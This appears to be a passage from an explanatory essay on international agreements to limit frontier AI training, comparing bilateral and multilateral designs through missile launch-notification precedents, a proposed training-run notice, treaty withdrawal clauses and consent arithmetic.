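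A country like Brazil that joined would therefore accept the same limits as the United States without getting a vote on them. Brazil might still join to get the chips, or because it feared superintelligence as much as the drafters do. But a government that doubted the danger would see the agreement as two rivals closing a technology to everyone else.

The council's consensus rule could also weaken inspections. The council has to approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites where someone suspects cheating. As the article on the council is worded, China and the United States could each block an inspection on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it. That rule is stronger on paper, but no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.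 The MIRI draft partly makes up for the weakness by letting each power use its own satellites and intelligence services.

The drafters accept that governments aren't ready for any of this and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. States already use one such measure for missiles, in both bilateral and multilateral forms.

### Two ways to announce a missile launch

In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The aim was to stop either side from mistaking a test for an attack. A notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should land. It stays valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require a new one. The notices go through a dedicated centre in each capital.

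The Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, extends the idea to many more countries. Members promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, and to exchange yearly declarations about their missile policies. Austria acts as the central contact.

| | 1988 agreement | Hague Code of Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Legally binding | Political commitment |
| **Members** | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | More than 140 states |
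| **Launches covered** | Long-range missiles from land or submarines | Ballistic missiles and space rockets |
| **Length of notice** | At least 24 hours | No fixed minimum |
| **Inspections** | None | None, although states can invite observers |

The bilateral agreement has lasted well. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. Members of the Hague Code have been less reliable. The United States sent no launch notices in the Code's early years, and Russia stopped sending its own for a time starting in 2008, complaining that others weren't doing their part. Many members without missiles also skip the yearly declaration.

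This doesn't prove that two states keep promises better than many do. The 1988 agreement is binding, covers fewer kinds of launch and addresses a danger that both governments took very seriously. Each side also has satellites that can detect a launch, so it would soon know if the other had failed to give notice. Any of these differences could explain the better record.

The multilateral version doesn't reach everyone either, since China, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and North Korea stayed out of the Hague Code. But Pakistan agreed to exchange launch notices with India in 2005, and China made a similar agreement with Russia in 2009. A state that refuses a code written by others may still accept a bilateral agreement with the neighbour that worries it most.

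### What a notice of a training run would need

A notice for the hypothetical American training run could be about as short as one for a missile launch. It might list the developer, the cluster's location, the start date (1 March), the planned compute (5e26 FLOP) and the expected end date (25 June). It wouldn't need to reveal the code or the training data.

The governments would first have to agree on which training runs to announce. An intercontinental missile is easy to recognise, but a compute threshold needs a common method of counting, including a rule on whether to count the computation used to generate synthetic data. The governments would also need more than the 24 hours' notice given for missile launches. A day is enough to warn radar operators, but another government might want to ask how the developer will protect the model's weights, and thirty days would give it time to get an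 answer.

A missile test is over within an hour, so its notice needs no updates, but the training run lasts 116 days and can change along the way. The developer's government should therefore send an update if the planned total rises by more than 10%, if the work moves to another cluster, or if the model gains access to the internet.

The biggest difference is that satellites can detect an unannounced launch but not an unannounced training run. States would need another source, such as a data centre's electricity use or its owner's records of chip-hours, to check whether the notices were complete. Even a partial check would help, because a developer that hid a very large run would also have to explain the electricity the run used.

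Governments would also have to get the information from the companies that carry out most training runs. The European Commission already receives notices under the AI Act, and an agreement could let it pass on the main facts. The American government would need a new statute or the developers' consent. Companies would object to telling 140 governments about their plans, since rivals could use a training run's start date and size to help guess the release date. A central contact could keep the full notice and send most members only the country, the month and the rough size.

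Washington and Beijing could begin with a bilateral version, using the incident channel they agreed on in September, and later open the same form to other states. But each would benefit less from it than the United States and the Soviet Union did from launch notices. Announcing a missile test protects a country from a mistaken counterattack, while announcing a training run mostly reassures others. Each government would therefore probably insist on a comparable notice in return.

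### Leaving an agreement

A state that joins any of these agreements will want to know how it can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None of these treaties sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty, such as evidence that the danger has passed. Most of their exit terms cover a single state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

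The notice a state must give before withdrawing is three months under New START and the Biological Weapons Convention, six months under the first START treaty and two years under the Washington Naval Treaty. Several treaties let a state withdraw only if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but the state itself decides whether they have. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is stricter, because a state that is fighting a war when its notice expires remains bound until the war ends.

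The consequences of withdrawal depend on how many parties a treaty has and which one leaves. The United States ended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia by withdrawing in 2002. North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, which many members still don't recognise, left the treaty in place for everyone else. The Paris Agreement also survived American withdrawal. But a treaty with more than two members can still end when one leaves, as the five-member Washington Naval Treaty did after Japan gave notice. A frontier AI treaty could probably survive the withdrawal of Portugal, but not of the United States or China.

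Finke recommends that a treaty limiting training computation require four months' notice before a member withdraws. He imagines that a state outside the treaty suddenly gets enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and begins building a data centre. The fastest builders so far have finished a frontier facility in about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. The notice period would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of those in 86 international agreements covered by an earlier study he cites.

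The four-month notice period is also slightly longer than the hypothetical 116-day training run. A state that gave notice on 1 March and secretly started the run the same day would finish on 25 June, about a week before its obligations ended. The notice period therefore protects the other members only if inspections continue throughout it. A longer period would give them more time to respond, but it would also hold back a law-abiding member for longer while an outsider caught up.

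The criteria for ending a treaty are missing, so Finke would write the limits first and the conditions for relaxing them later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI that escapes control. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. This gives researchers time to learn what safe development requires, but it also gives a government that wants no limits a reason to reject every proposal and wait for the treaty to end.

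Finke wouldn't include a withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, and he cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That is an odd precedent, because Japan used the treaty's exit terms to end it. Leaving the clause out might not stop a state from withdrawing anyway. Under the general law of treaties, a state can sometimes withdraw if the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, or if an unforeseen change has transformed its obligations. Finke thinks a breakthrough by an outsider could be such a change.

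An agreement on a single run avoids most of these problems because it expires by itself. But its members then have to decide whether to cooperate again, and each can leave by declining the next agreement.

### The two models compared

| | Two states | Many states |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Days for a simple channel, often years for a treaty with inspections | Usually years, and sometimes decades for specific duties |
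| **Coverage** | Most of today's frontier computing power, but no data centres in third countries | Every state that joins, though important ones may stay out |
| **Verification** | Each side inspects the other and can respond in kind | One agency can inspect in many countries, if members can't easily block it |
| **Adaptation** | Both governments must agree to each change | Slow by amendment, faster if members let a technical body change the numbers |
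| **Exit** | One departure ends the agreement | The agreement survives most departures, but probably not that of the United States or China |
| **Legitimacy** | Other states face the risks without a vote | More states have a say, unless a few keep all the vetoes |

Some of these differences depend more on an agreement's design than on how many states join it. The MIRI draft would have many members but adapt quickly, because its director could change a threshold at once. That speed would make it less legitimate. A bilateral agreement could gain some legitimacy if the two governments published it and let others comment, but they would lose some of the secrecy that makes frank talks possible.

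### Do individual terms suit two parties and general rules suit many?

The START treaties and the Iran nuclear deal don't fit the idea that individual terms suit two parties and general rules suit many. Two other agreements don't fit it either, because they set general rules for only two parties. The 1988 agreement covers every launch of the missiles it describes, and the same two states agreed in 1974 to keep all their underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons.

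There are exceptions among larger groups too. The five members of the Washington Naval Treaty accepted general limits on the size of warships, but they also named individual ships to scrap. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections under a three-party arrangement with the United States and the agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. The IAEA's facility attachments each set terms for a single plant, within a system of well over a hundred states.

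Consent does get harder to obtain as more governments have to give it. Suppose each government has a 95% chance of approving a given training run in time, independently of the others. About 90% of runs would go ahead on schedule if two governments had to approve them, but only about 60% would if ten did. With 40 runs a year, ten governments would delay or block about 16, compared with about 4 for two governments.

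Treaties with many members can avoid this by giving individual cases to a smaller body, as the IAEA's system and the MIRI draft both do. Two states can decide such cases themselves more easily, but they also have good reason to want general rules, because a lasting agreement gives both sides more to lose by cheating.

The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty could name the ships they would scrap because those ships already existed. Negotiators could list today's largest data centres in the same way, but not training runs that nobody has planned yet. A lasting treaty, whether it had two members or a hundred, would therefore need a general rule for those runs or a body that decides on each one.
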